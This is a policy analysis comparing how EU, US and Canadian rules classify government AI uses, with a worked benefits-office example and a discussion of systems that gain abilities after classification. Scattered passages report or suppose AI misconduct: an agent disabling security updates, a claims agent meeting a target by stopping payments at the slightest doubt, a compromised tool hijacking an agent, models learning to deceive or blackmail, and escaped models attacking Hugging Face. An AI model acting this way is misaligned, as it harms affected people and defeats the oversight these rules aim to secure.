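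A Senate panel took a step in that direction in June with its version of the annual defense bill, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

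The rule on planning would go further than the directive because it covers planning an attack, not only the weapon. It would apply to software like Maven whether or not that software counts as a weapon system. But the bill uses the Pentagon's phrase without defining it, so an officer who has only a few seconds for each target might still comply.

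## One assistant placed under each scheme

Suppose a public agency buys one general-purpose assistant and uses it in three ways. Staff draft letters with it (A), the personnel office uses it to rank job applicants (B), and technical staff connect it to the agency's databases as an agent that checks benefit claims and can stop payments (C). No agency is subject to EU, US and Canadian rules at once, so this example places the same assistant in a benefits office in an EU country, a US civilian agency and a Canadian federal department.

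| Use | EU | US civilian agencies | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drafting letters | High-risk, unless the vendor's documents consistently exclude the listed uses | Not high-impact, because officials decide before they ask for a draft | Outside the directive, because the draft informs no decision about a client |
| B. Ranking job applicants | High-risk, because evaluating applicants is on the list | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for inviting or rejecting people | Inside the directive, because the ranking informs an appointment; the score sets the level |
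| C. Checking claims and stopping payments | High-risk, because deciding on essential benefits is on the list | High-impact, because the agent's output is the only basis for stopping a payment | Inside the directive, probably at level III, because the effects on claimants are serious |

The EU tiers won't impose duties until December 2027, and the first row depends on guidelines that the Commission hasn't finished. The US and Canadian rules already apply.

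### What decides each tier

Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the EU risk tier for using the assistant to write letters depends on what the vendor wrote about other uses, which this office may never try. If that makes the assistant high-risk, the compliance burden may still be fairly small. For credit scoring, the European Commission wants the compliance checks on a system with many purposes to cover only its high-risk purpose. If the same applied to assistants, the vendor would have to test how well its product ranks applicants, but not how well it writes letters.

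In all three places, letters are an easy case only if the official decides before the assistant drafts. For example, an official may have already refused a claim and want the refusal put in plain language. In a similar example about promotions, the Commission exempts a writing assistant that polishes evaluations managers have already completed and must check again afterward. But if the official pastes in a claimant's file and asks for a refusal letter, the assistant has to find the grounds for refusing. In the United States, its text might then be a principal basis for the decision, and in Canada it would be information that supports one. The agency's records would still describe the use as drafting letters.

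When the assistant is used for ranking, its tier under the EU and Canadian schemes depends on the task, so the personnel office can classify the use before anyone has tried it. Its tier under the US scheme depends on how much officials will rely on the result.

The claims agent is high-risk in the EU on two grounds. The list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and systems they use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Either ground is enough, so the agent would stay high-risk even if it lost the power to stop payments. The Commission also counts systems that only flag suspicious applications for a case handler, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal, and systems that rank applications for income support when staff are short, because the order affects when people get their money. US agencies must decide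 for themselves whether an applicant's place in the queue counts as a significant effect.

The EU list's entry on benefits covers housing, sickness and unemployment benefits but not tax relief, even if the relief is worth as much to the person who receives it. The entry also protects only natural persons, so it would not cover an agent that checked companies' claims for reimbursement. The US definition covers the access of "an individual or entity" to government programs, as the law firm Wiley quotes it in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, and Canada's directive also protects businesses. An agent that wrongly stopped a small company's subsidy could therefore be in the strict US tier and covered by Canada's directive, but not be on the EU list.

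In Canada, the agent's score on the questionnaire determines whether it may work as described. The most serious answers about the decision and its impact would give the agent 60 of the 169 points. It would need 27 of the other 109 to reach level III, or 42 if the department qualified for the deduction for precautions. An opaque model that reads health and income records could easily score that many. At level II the agent could act alone, but at level III, under the 2023 text of the directive, a person must make the final decision, so the agent could only propose stopping a payment. The US and EU rules both require human oversight of such an agent, but neither requires a person to make the final decision.

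The US defense rules barely apply to the example. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and none of the three uses involves one. The withdrawn 2024 framework would probably have covered the ranking, but no public set of tiers has replaced it. At most, the civilian rules apply if the assistant runs on an ordinary Pentagon office network.

### Changing one fact at a time

| What changes | EU | US civilian agencies | Canada |
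|---|---|---|---|
| An official signs off each decision | Ranking and claims agent stay high-risk | Both can leave the tier, but only if the official's own review justifies the decision | Both stay inside the directive, and the score may fall |
| The vendor's terms forbid the use | Letters leave the tier; for ranking, the agency may take on the provider's duties | No effect on the tier | No effect on whether the directive applies |
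| Staff quietly rank applicants with the letter-writing assistant | No change if the assistant was already high-risk; otherwise the agency may become the provider without knowing | The use becomes high-impact once officials rely on the ranking | The directive applies at once, but nobody has done an assessment |

The vendor's terms affect an agency's regulatory position only in the EU, where they mostly determine who is responsible. If the terms exclude hiring, ranking applicants is still high-risk, because the ranking is just as likely to be unfair, but the agency has to take on the provider's obligations. The terms matter even less for the claims agent, because an agency that has an agent built for its own use and runs it under its own name is already the provider. In the United States and Canada, an agency that ignores the terms breaches its contract, but the tier of the use stays the same.

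If staff start using the assistant to rank applicants without telling anyone, the legal position can change under all three schemes, but none of them has a mechanism to detect the change. OMB requires each US agency's Chief AI Officer to track high-impact uses and decisions about which uses qualify, but a manager who thinks of the assistant as a writing tool has no decision to report. In Canada, a missing assessment looks the same as one that was never needed.

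The EU draft does best here if the vendor advertised the assistant for everything. The vendor would then have had to test it for hiring before selling it, so the manager would be secretly using a tested product. This is the strongest practical argument for paragraph 12, because only that rule of the three can protect applicants from a use nobody has declared. The protection disappears once the vendor's documents consistently exclude hiring.

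Agencies could find such uses by searching the assistant's logs for uploaded résumés, or by asking the hiring manager in writing how each shortlist was made. OMB requires US agencies to set clear expectations for staff about appropriate AI use, especially in consequential decisions, which gives them a reason to do both.

### What a human reviewer changes

The EU and US positions on human review are closer than the table suggests. The Commission doesn't let a sign-off change the tier, but it does take the reviewer into account when it applies the exceptions, and its examples from benefits offices show how:

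- A chatbot that tells a case handler a fact about the claimant, such as their age, is exempt if the handler must check the information.
- A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, even though the handler makes the decision.
- A tool that summarizes medical reports is exempt if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

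The third example is generous, since a summary determines what a busy handler looks at first. Its condition is much like OPM's for hiring tools, that an official review the evidence and not just the AI's account of it. But an EU provider describes the review before it sells the tool, and the tool stays exempt as long as that description holds on paper. A US agency has to consider what its officials actually do, so if they stop opening the medical reports, the summaries may become a principal basis for their decisions. Canada's directive covers all three tools, because each gives an officer information during a decision.

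The Commission uses a reliance test in one area, decisions about existing employees such as promotion or dismissal. It counts a system as making the decision if a manager formally decides but "significantly relies" on the output. This test is easier to meet than the US principal-basis test, and a provider has to judge how managers will behave before it has any customers.

All of this assumes that people actually carry out the review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us", but only if the agents have minimal privileges and run on monitored networks under a good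 risk management framework. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that people should stay in the loop.

Rojas speaks for one part of one department, and about network security rather than benefits or hiring. But if the staff shortage is general, it can change which US tier a tool belongs in. An agency can keep its ranking tool out of the high-impact tier by having officials read every application. If it loses those officials, the tool becomes high-impact, and the agency must test it, monitor it and arrange human oversight with fewer people. The agency will be tempted to keep the old classification and have the remaining officials sign off on applications without properly reviewing them.

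Whether human review is affordable depends on which decisions officials have to check. Suppose the claims agent checks 3,000 claims a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, so one official can do about 30 a day. Reviewing every claim would take 100 officials. If the agent proposes to stop 5% of payments, reviewing only those proposals would take five. This would miss claimants whom the agent wrongly left on full payment, but those mistakes don't leave claimants unable to pay the rent. Rojas may well be right about reviewing every claim but wrong about reviewing only the proposals to stop payments, which is the step that does the harm.

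Those five officials could still approve whatever the agent proposes. The European Commission notes that job center caseworkers with many applications may rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An agency could measure the problem by mixing a few proposals it knows are wrong into each day's work and counting how many the officials catch. None of the three schemes requires this test, but human review gives little reason to treat a tool more leniently if officials miss most of the planted errors.

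US agencies also exclude tools from the high-impact tier because their tasks are narrow. The Department of Health and Human Services has a tool that extracts details from scanned notices about families whom border officers have separated, information that staff had previously tracked by hand and inconsistently. According to FedScoop, the department listed the tool as safety-impacting one year and presumed it to be high-impact the next, but then decided that it wasn't because it was "narrowly focused" on extracting data. The EU would probably also treat extraction alone as a narrow procedural task. In both places, this reasoning holds only if someone would notice a wrong entry. If the tool misses a child's name, the official who searches the database may have no reason to open the notice.

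### What is different about the claims agent

The claims agent is in a strict tier in the EU and the United States, and probably in Canada, but very different agents fall into the same tier. In the EU, an agent that can stop a single payment after checking two records is high-risk, and so is one that can stop 50,000 payments overnight. Agencies must test and oversee their agents, but they have to work out what to test.

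Describing an agent's use in advance is hard because the agent chooses its steps while it works. If an official tells it to clear the overdue reviews of housing benefit, it might ask one claimant for a payslip. For the next, it might search an employment database, find a salary payment that belongs to someone with a similar name, and stop the benefit. The description "checks benefit claims" covers both cases. An agent can also follow an instruction in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that must keep a system running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. A claims agent with a target for reducing overpayments could meet it by stopping payments at the slightest doubt.

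Combining permissions also adds risk. A program in a benefits office might reasonably read claims, search income records, send letters or change a payment's status. An agent that can do all four can go from suspecting a problem to stopping a payment without involving anyone else. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts for convenience, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

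A single permission can also decide the US tier. While the claims agent can only read files and prepare cases, and an official reviews the evidence for each one, its use may not be high-impact. Its use becomes high-impact once it can change a payment's status by itself. The person granting that permission is likely a database administrator, who may never have heard of the principal-basis test. In the EU, the use is high-risk with or without the permission. In Canada, the change turns partial automation into full automation, and the department would have to revise its assessment.

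Some agents also create sub-agents to do parts of the work. One might extract a claimant's income from documents, another compare it with the legal limit, and a third stop the payment. The first sub-agent resembles the health department's tool, and on its own it would look harmless in the United States, where OMB's rules apply to an AI function, not the whole system around it. But a misplaced decimal point in the income figure would make the decision wrong even if the other two worked perfectly. The Commission handles this better because it assesses linked agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose. Canada's directive covers every part that contributes to the decision.

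Judging the parts together settles the tier but doesn't help a claimant find out what went wrong. The joint guidance describes several agents that approve payments together. Their scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to find the step that caused a mistake or to assign responsibility. A case handler would have the same trouble explaining a stopped payment.

### The joint guidance on agents

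The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency are among the agencies behind the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It offers security advice and creates no tiers, but it is relevant to all the agents that the three schemes cover and to many that they don't.

It mainly recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and adding access and independence in stages, as testing justifies them. Organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also consider whether a simpler solution would do and whether the task is worth doing at all. Until security practices and standards mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritize being able to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency.

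One stricter passage says organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, it rules out the claims agent, since stopping someone's benefits is neither. CISA's announcement includes monitoring, threat modeling and limits on access among the recommendations but omits the restriction to low-risk tasks. An agency that read only the announcement might think a well-secured claims agent was acceptable.

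The agencies also recommend sorting an agent's actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. For the benefits office, this is more useful than a tier. The assistant could read a claim or ask for a missing payslip without approval, because a mistaken request would do little harm. Stopping a payment would always need approval, because the claimant might miss the rent before the office paid the money back.

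The guidance also recommends checking an agent's permissions each time it acts instead of once at startup, and preventing it from raising its own privileges. If the agent creates sub-agents, any permissions it delegates to them should expire and be recorded. Unlike the tiers in all three schemes, these measures work even if the agency has described the agent's purpose badly.

Suppose the benefits office follows this advice. The agent gathers the documents and proposes which payments to stop, and an official opens the file and decides. In the EU the agent is still high-risk, as it was when it could stop payments by itself. In Canada the office has met the main condition of level III. In the United States the agent may no longer be high-impact, and the agency could then skip testing whether its proposals are good.

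## When a system gains abilities after it was classified

An agency classifies an AI tool as it is on the day of the assessment, but the tool may change considerably within months. For example, a benefits office could buy an assistant that drafts letters and find, after an update, that it can also analyze a spreadsheet of claims. Every scheme has rules for reopening a classification, but most of these rules apply only to systems already in a strict tier. They may not cover a lower-tier system whose new abilities could move it into a strict one.

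### Four kinds of change

A system can gain abilities when its model, its tools or the way people prompt it changes. People can also start using an unchanged system for a new purpose.

| Change | Who makes it | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated model | The supplier, perhaps without notice | The assistant can now read scanned payslips that it used to get wrong |
| New tools or data | Often an administrator in the office | The assistant can now search income records |
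| Better prompts or surrounding software | Any employee, or the supplier | A caseworker shares a prompt that makes the assistant check a claim rule by rule |
| Drift in use | Nobody in particular | Staff who used the assistant to find documents now accept its opinion of the claim |

Changes to prompts and surrounding software can greatly improve a system's performance. Suppose a model writes a correct program in half its attempts. If the software lets it try four times and runs tests to identify a correct program, and the attempts are independent, the system will succeed in about 94% of cases (1 − 0.5⁴). The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But an assessment that allowed one attempt per task would be out of date, even though the model had not changed.

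Products often change in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Anthropic's vending-machine agent, for instance, improved in the company's own offices with a later version but still failed at the *Wall Street Journal*. This is one product in two places, but it suggests that the setting can matter as much as the version. To separate the causes, a tester has to change one thing at a time and run the same tasks before and after each change. A model's developer can do this with the tools it expects customers to use, but not with the ones they add later.

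In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) follows a hiring tool through changes of this kind. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department might periodically retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or use it for all the company's jobs. The department might also lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page, which can change who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. These cases are invented, so they show where the law is unclear, but not how often systems change.

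Another of Schnurr's cases shows that a system can get worse because a different one improved. A hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another to warn ward staff when a patient's condition deteriorates. The ward system sets looser alarm limits for patients whose estimated surgical risk is low. The supplier of the surgical system then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested with, and it may miss deteriorating patients it would have caught before. An agent that relies on several other systems has the same problem with each of them.

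### The EU's test: substantial modification

The EU's main trigger for reassessment is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change, made after a system goes on sale or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Under Article 43(4), the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current customer will keep using it. Article 25(1)(b) makes anyone else who makes such a modification the new provider, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system.

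The concept of substantial modification comes from product safety law. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, as Schnurr summarizes it, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. This rule works well for a machine with a new motor, but a new language model can behave differently on every task, so a provider would struggle to tell which old tests still hold.

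In the retailer's case, Schnurr thinks the modification would probably be substantial if the company started using the tool to evaluate its own employees for promotion, fed it attendance records and added a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. It is much less clear whether lowering the cut-off or retraining on fresh data of the same kind would be a substantial modification.

Providers have some control over whether a change requires a new assessment, because they can plan for it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance. The words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition of a substantial modification extend a similar allowance to other high-risk systems. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader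 initial assessment leaves fewer changes that need another one.

The difficult part is deciding how broad a plan can be, especially for a replacement model that doesn't exist yet. A clause that the provider "may update the model from time to time" doesn't specify any planned change. A better plan would set a test for any replacement: it must rank 2,000 past applications at least as accurately as the old model, must not do noticeably worse for any group of applicants, and must not come with new tools. An authority could check whether the provider followed that plan. The Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

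Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each make a hiring tool one point less accurate for older applicants, none may look substantial, but together they lower accuracy for that group by ten points. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial one, but would otherwise keep routine updates outside the rules. CERRE's work on the subject had support or input from member companies including Apple and Microsoft, which update software constantly and would benefit from keeping routine updates outside the rules. The periodic check still seems worthwhile, because the provider would only have to rerun its original tests.

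The provider is responsible for noticing changes. It must collect data on how its system performs throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The Commission's guidance on these monitoring plans is due by September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious risks. They see how the system affects people but may not know that it has changed. Schnurr finds no duty for customers who modify a system to tell the original provider.

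Responsibility is especially unclear when the provider of a hiring tool builds it on another company's model. If the model's developer replaces the model, the hiring tool may suddenly change. Article 25(1)(b), read literally, could make the developer the provider of a hiring tool it has never seen, because it covers any third party that makes a substantial modification, but lawmakers can hardly have meant that. Article 25(4) is more practical because it requires a written agreement between the tool's provider and its suppliers on the information and help the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to demand notice before each update.

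Companies often test a new version of a system on some of their users to compare it with the old one. Schnurr notes that this could count either as research, which the Act mostly exempts, or as deployment of a modified system. If a company did this with a hiring tool, a version that nobody had assessed would rank some applicants, who would be unlikely to regard that as research.

### What reopens a classification in Canada and the United States

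In Canada, a department has to complete the questionnaire again after a significant modification to a system's functionality or scope, and it may have to update its privacy and security assessments. The government counts upgraded analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, and use for a related or different service as significant. Security patches, ordinary maintenance and moving to another host don't count, and neither does retraining that leaves the system's capabilities much the same.

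Unlike the EU, Canada makes no exception for planned changes. A department that knew a stronger model was coming would still have to reassess the system when the model arrived. The senior official in charge of the program is responsible for the reassessment but depends on the supplier to report updates. The department's own evidence consists of the system's results, clients' complaints and, under the 2024 draft of the directive, records of overrides.

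When a US civilian agency assesses the impact of a high-impact AI use, the assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a procedure for reassessing the system after a significant modification. OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This definition covers all four kinds of change, including drift in use. Agencies must also design their monitoring to detect changes to the system, its data and the context of use.

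OMB also accepts that an agency may have no access to the model. Before deployment, the agency can test the service by querying it and observing the answers, or by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back. It could repeat the test every month to find updates the vendor hasn't announced. But scores from small test sets can vary a lot by chance. If a tool gets 80% of 200 cases right, its score can differ by almost 8 percentage points between two random samples of that size. With 2,000 cases, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Using the same cases each time usually makes the comparison more precise.

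Such a test can only measure abilities the agency already knows about. Testing the assistant on past claims would show that it has become better at summarizing them, but not that it can now run code.

The US rules also have a gap for AI embedded in ordinary software. OMB's memo requires a reassessment procedure for modifications to "an underlying AI system", but its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor. If a software company added a much stronger assistant to a word processor that an agency already used, the agency might conclude that it had nothing to reassess. The rest of the memo suggests otherwise, because it applies to any functionality that relies on AI.

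The Pentagon's rule for weapons is the most specific about when a change requires a new review. If an autonomous weapon has already had a senior review, the Pentagon requires another for a modified version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and so falls outside the earlier approval. It also requires a senior review when a modification turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one.

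| Scheme | What reopens the classification | Who must notice | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk tier | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change | The provider's tests and monitoring; the deployer's logs |
| Canada | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | The official in charge of the program | Results, complaints and whatever the supplier discloses |
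| US high-impact tier | A significant modification, or a periodic review | The agency | Its own monitoring and test queries |
| US autonomous weapons | A modification that takes the weapon outside its approval | The military organization modifying the weapon | Its own tests of the weapon |

The military is best placed to notice a change because it usually orders the modification itself. Chatbot users have the least evidence of a change because they see only the chatbot's answers. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, suppliers of national security AI need the government's approval for material changes. None of the civilian schemes gives customers that power.

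### A stronger model behind the same chatbot

Suppose the supplier of an office chatbot replaces its model over a weekend with a stronger one that can write and run code. The website, contract and manual all still exclude the uses on the EU's high-risk list. On Friday, an employee who uploads a spreadsheet of 3,000 benefit claims gets a rough description of its contents. On Monday, given the same spreadsheet, the chatbot writes a program, scores each claim for signs of fraud and returns a ranked list.

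| Scheme | The office chatbot, used for letters and other routine work | The same model swap in a system already under the strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No trigger | Probably a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for it |
| Canada | No trigger | A new questionnaire, because the system's capabilities have increased |
| US civilian agencies | No trigger, though the Chief AI Officer may look at the use again | A reassessment, if the earlier tests have become misleading |
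| US weapons | Not a weapon | A new senior review, if the new algorithm takes an autonomous weapon outside its approval |

In the EU, the office chatbot has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare the new one with. Its intended purpose is the same, so it has not become high-risk. The result could differ for a product whose documents are ambiguous. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines gives weight to whether a system is capable of high-risk uses and whether people are likely to try them. A stronger model makes both more likely, so it might push such a product into the high-risk tier even if its documents stay the same.

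If the supplier had marketed the chatbot for any use, it would already be high-risk under the draft. The ability to run code raises new questions about security and human oversight, both covered by the high-risk requirements, so the supplier would probably need a new assessment. None of this applies before December 2027. After that, replacing the model would probably count as the significant design change that ends the exemption for older systems.

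The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models do apply now, but to the developer of the new model. If the developer used enough computation to put the model in the systemic-risk tier, it has to assess the model's dangers, including those that come with running code. Further training doesn't restart the process. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, the original developer's later work on the same large training run counts as part of the same model's life. The office might not learn anything from this, because the model's documentation goes to companies that build systems with it.

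In Canada, the new questionnaire might make no difference even for a system under the directive. The questionnaire has no questions about tools, so a system that can now run code could get the same score and safeguards as before, even though the department had carried out its duty.

In the United States, an agency that uses a chatbot for letters has no duty to monitor it, because the monitoring rules cover only high-impact uses. Once an official uses a ranked list from the chatbot to decide whose payments to stop, that use becomes high-impact. The agency should have tested and assessed that use beforehand, but it couldn't have done so for an ability it didn't know the chatbot had.

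When a system gains a new ability, the person most likely to notice is an employee who uses it, and that employee will probably be pleased. An agency could improve its own chances of noticing by requiring in the contract that the vendor give advance notice of new models and leave new tools off until an administrator turns them on. The agency could also record the model version and the list of tools each time it classifies a use, so that whoever turned on a new tool would know the classification was out of date.

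Such a record would not work as well for an agent with broad access. Schnurr describes a supplier that adds planning and outside tools to a general-purpose chatbot, which then begins to contribute to high-risk purposes inside a customer's systems, though no one chose to use it that way. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to this case because it applies when someone has modified the intended purpose. Here, the supplier changed only what the system can do, and the customer changed nothing.

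### When a customer becomes the provider of the model

Customers can also change the model itself, and the EU has a separate test for that. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the range of things the model can do, how well it does them or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

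The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more computation. For many large language models, training takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 9 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10^24. A customer would have to train the model on 5 trillion more tokens to reach it. A bank that trained it once on a billion tokens of its own files would use 6 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

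If a customer can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the Commission's general threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. This fallback can be much stricter than the usual test. If a developer secretly used 10^26 operations, the fallback is a tenth of the true threshold.

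A company that crosses the threshold has to document its own modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and summarize that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company then has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

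Adding tools can't meet this test because the test counts only the computation used to make the model. That includes any further training and the generation of private training data, even data that the company later discards. Better prompts don't count either, nor does software that lets the model retry until it succeeds.

The indicator's main purpose is to spare thousands of small firms the duties of a model developer when they adapt a model to their own documents, and it is reasonable for that. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present, but more as companies use more computation on them. It also calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capabilities. A company could use far less than a third of the original computation to remove a model's safety behavior, which might change the risk more than training it on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Because the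 figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that company as the provider. It would be harder to treat a company as the provider if it only connected the model to a bank account, since it has not modified the model.

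## Whether use is the right thing to classify

Chatbots and agents are hard to classify under any scheme that sorts AI by use, but another basis would not necessarily work better. A government could instead sort AI by the model's abilities, by the company that develops it, or by what an agent may do without human approval. Each would cover some dangers that a list of uses misses, but not all the dangers that the list covers.

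### The case for use

How much harm an AI system can do to people often depends on where someone uses it. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of startups by the German nonprofit appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives examples. Software that plans work shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk under the EU AI Act, but could easily become high-risk if it plans them from employees' characteristics. Software that predicts when a machine will fail may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. A regulator could not tell these cases apart by testing the model.

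Regulators in a sector also know what harm mistakes can do there. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of criminal justice in England and Wales that found 61 AI tools across 45 police forces. About a third use language models, mostly to summarize, transcribe and search for information early in a case. A police inspector can judge what happens when a summary leaves out a witness's doubts, but the model's developer probably can't, and may not know that the police are a customer.

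Most uses need no control, and control is expensive. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the EU AI Act. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" for US agencies even to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately, but still requires a separate entry for each high-impact use.

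In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that classifying AI by use greatly reduces the regulatory burden. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They think such rules burden thousands of companies that only use AI, and lead senior managers to take over decisions that staff could have made by experimenting.

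The Texas example is mainly an argument against loose definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared the Texas bill would cover software that writes a job description from a recruiter's notes, which the EU's draft guidelines exempt. But the EU list does include targeted job advertisements, and Friedler's criticism of the US principal-basis test showed that a wide test has advantages. A government that wants to cover AI that subtly influences decisions has to accept more paperwork for harmless tools.

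### Purpose as a choice of words

A system's purpose depends partly on how people describe it. Under paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines, a provider can change its system's tier by rewording its documents.

The Commission's answer is to require providers to state the same purpose in everything they publish. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the draft guidelines, a provider whose system has several potential uses must also describe them. The consistency requirement catches a company that gives the regulator one purpose and its customers another, but not one that excludes hiring in all its documents while knowing that customers will ignore the exclusion.

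The objection is weaker against the US civilian and Canadian rules because the agency that uses the system also describes the use. It can report what its staff do, whereas a seller can only state an intention. Wording still matters for other questions, such as whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision or just one input. Written purposes also fail when the parties don't trust each other. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon denied wanting either use the company prohibited but refused to accept the prohibition.

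### A product in every tier

A general-purpose system can fall into every risk tier at once. The appliedAI Institute for Europe collected 2,451 uses from 628 German startups, about four each, and concluded that the Act's assumption that a system has one intended purpose might not always hold. The same document-analysis software could be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

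A general-purpose model can fall into several tiers without contradiction, just as a van may need one kind of insurance to carry parcels and another to carry paying passengers. The US rules for civilian agencies classify each use of a chatbot separately. This works as long as someone knows when the use changes, but a manager using a chatbot, or an agent in the middle of a task, can start a new use without anyone noticing. The objection therefore holds for chatbots and agents when nobody checks a record of what they do, and much less for products that companies build on the same models for a single job.

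### Dangers that come with the model

Some dangers don't depend on the stated use. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn to deceive people during training, before it has any users, and that users have little chance of detecting this. A rule that holds users responsible for risk makes little sense if the risk is that the system might blackmail them. To regulate by use, lawmakers would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a technology that is still acquiring new abilities.

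Defenders of use-based rules have a partial reply on cyberattacks and weapons. When a person asks a model for help with an attack, the attack is a use, and it is already a crime. But few attackers will comply with requirements such as impact assessments, so only the company that runs the model is in a position to stop it from helping. This reply does not work at all for loss of control, since nobody had told OpenAI's escaped models to attack Hugging Face.

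This objection is the strongest of the three, but it is a reason to add other rules rather than drop the list of uses. A perfectly controlled model can still help an employer reject people unfairly. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this by limiting their proposal to the most advanced AI and leaving open how to regulate narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

### Whether people can classify reliably

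A list of uses is only useful if people who apply it to the same system usually get the same answer. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the first large test, sorted 106 business systems under the drafts of the Act then in negotiation. It classified 19 (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

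The doubts were concentrated in a few areas. Nine of the ten personnel systems were plainly high-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the doubt arose because the rules don't define what counts as a safety component, or when a company that looks for fraud is acting on behalf of the police. The study's working group included companies that would have to comply. The study also reported that European officials placed most of the unclear cases in the lower tier.

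appliedAI's newer study of German startups, which used the final Act, had fewer unclear cases. It could not place 69 of the 628 startups (11%), and of the other 559 it put 25.4% in the high-risk tier, 26.3% in the tier with transparency duties and 48.3% in the low-risk tier. The drop from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the law became clearer, because the samples differ and the newer study relied on short descriptions from company websites.

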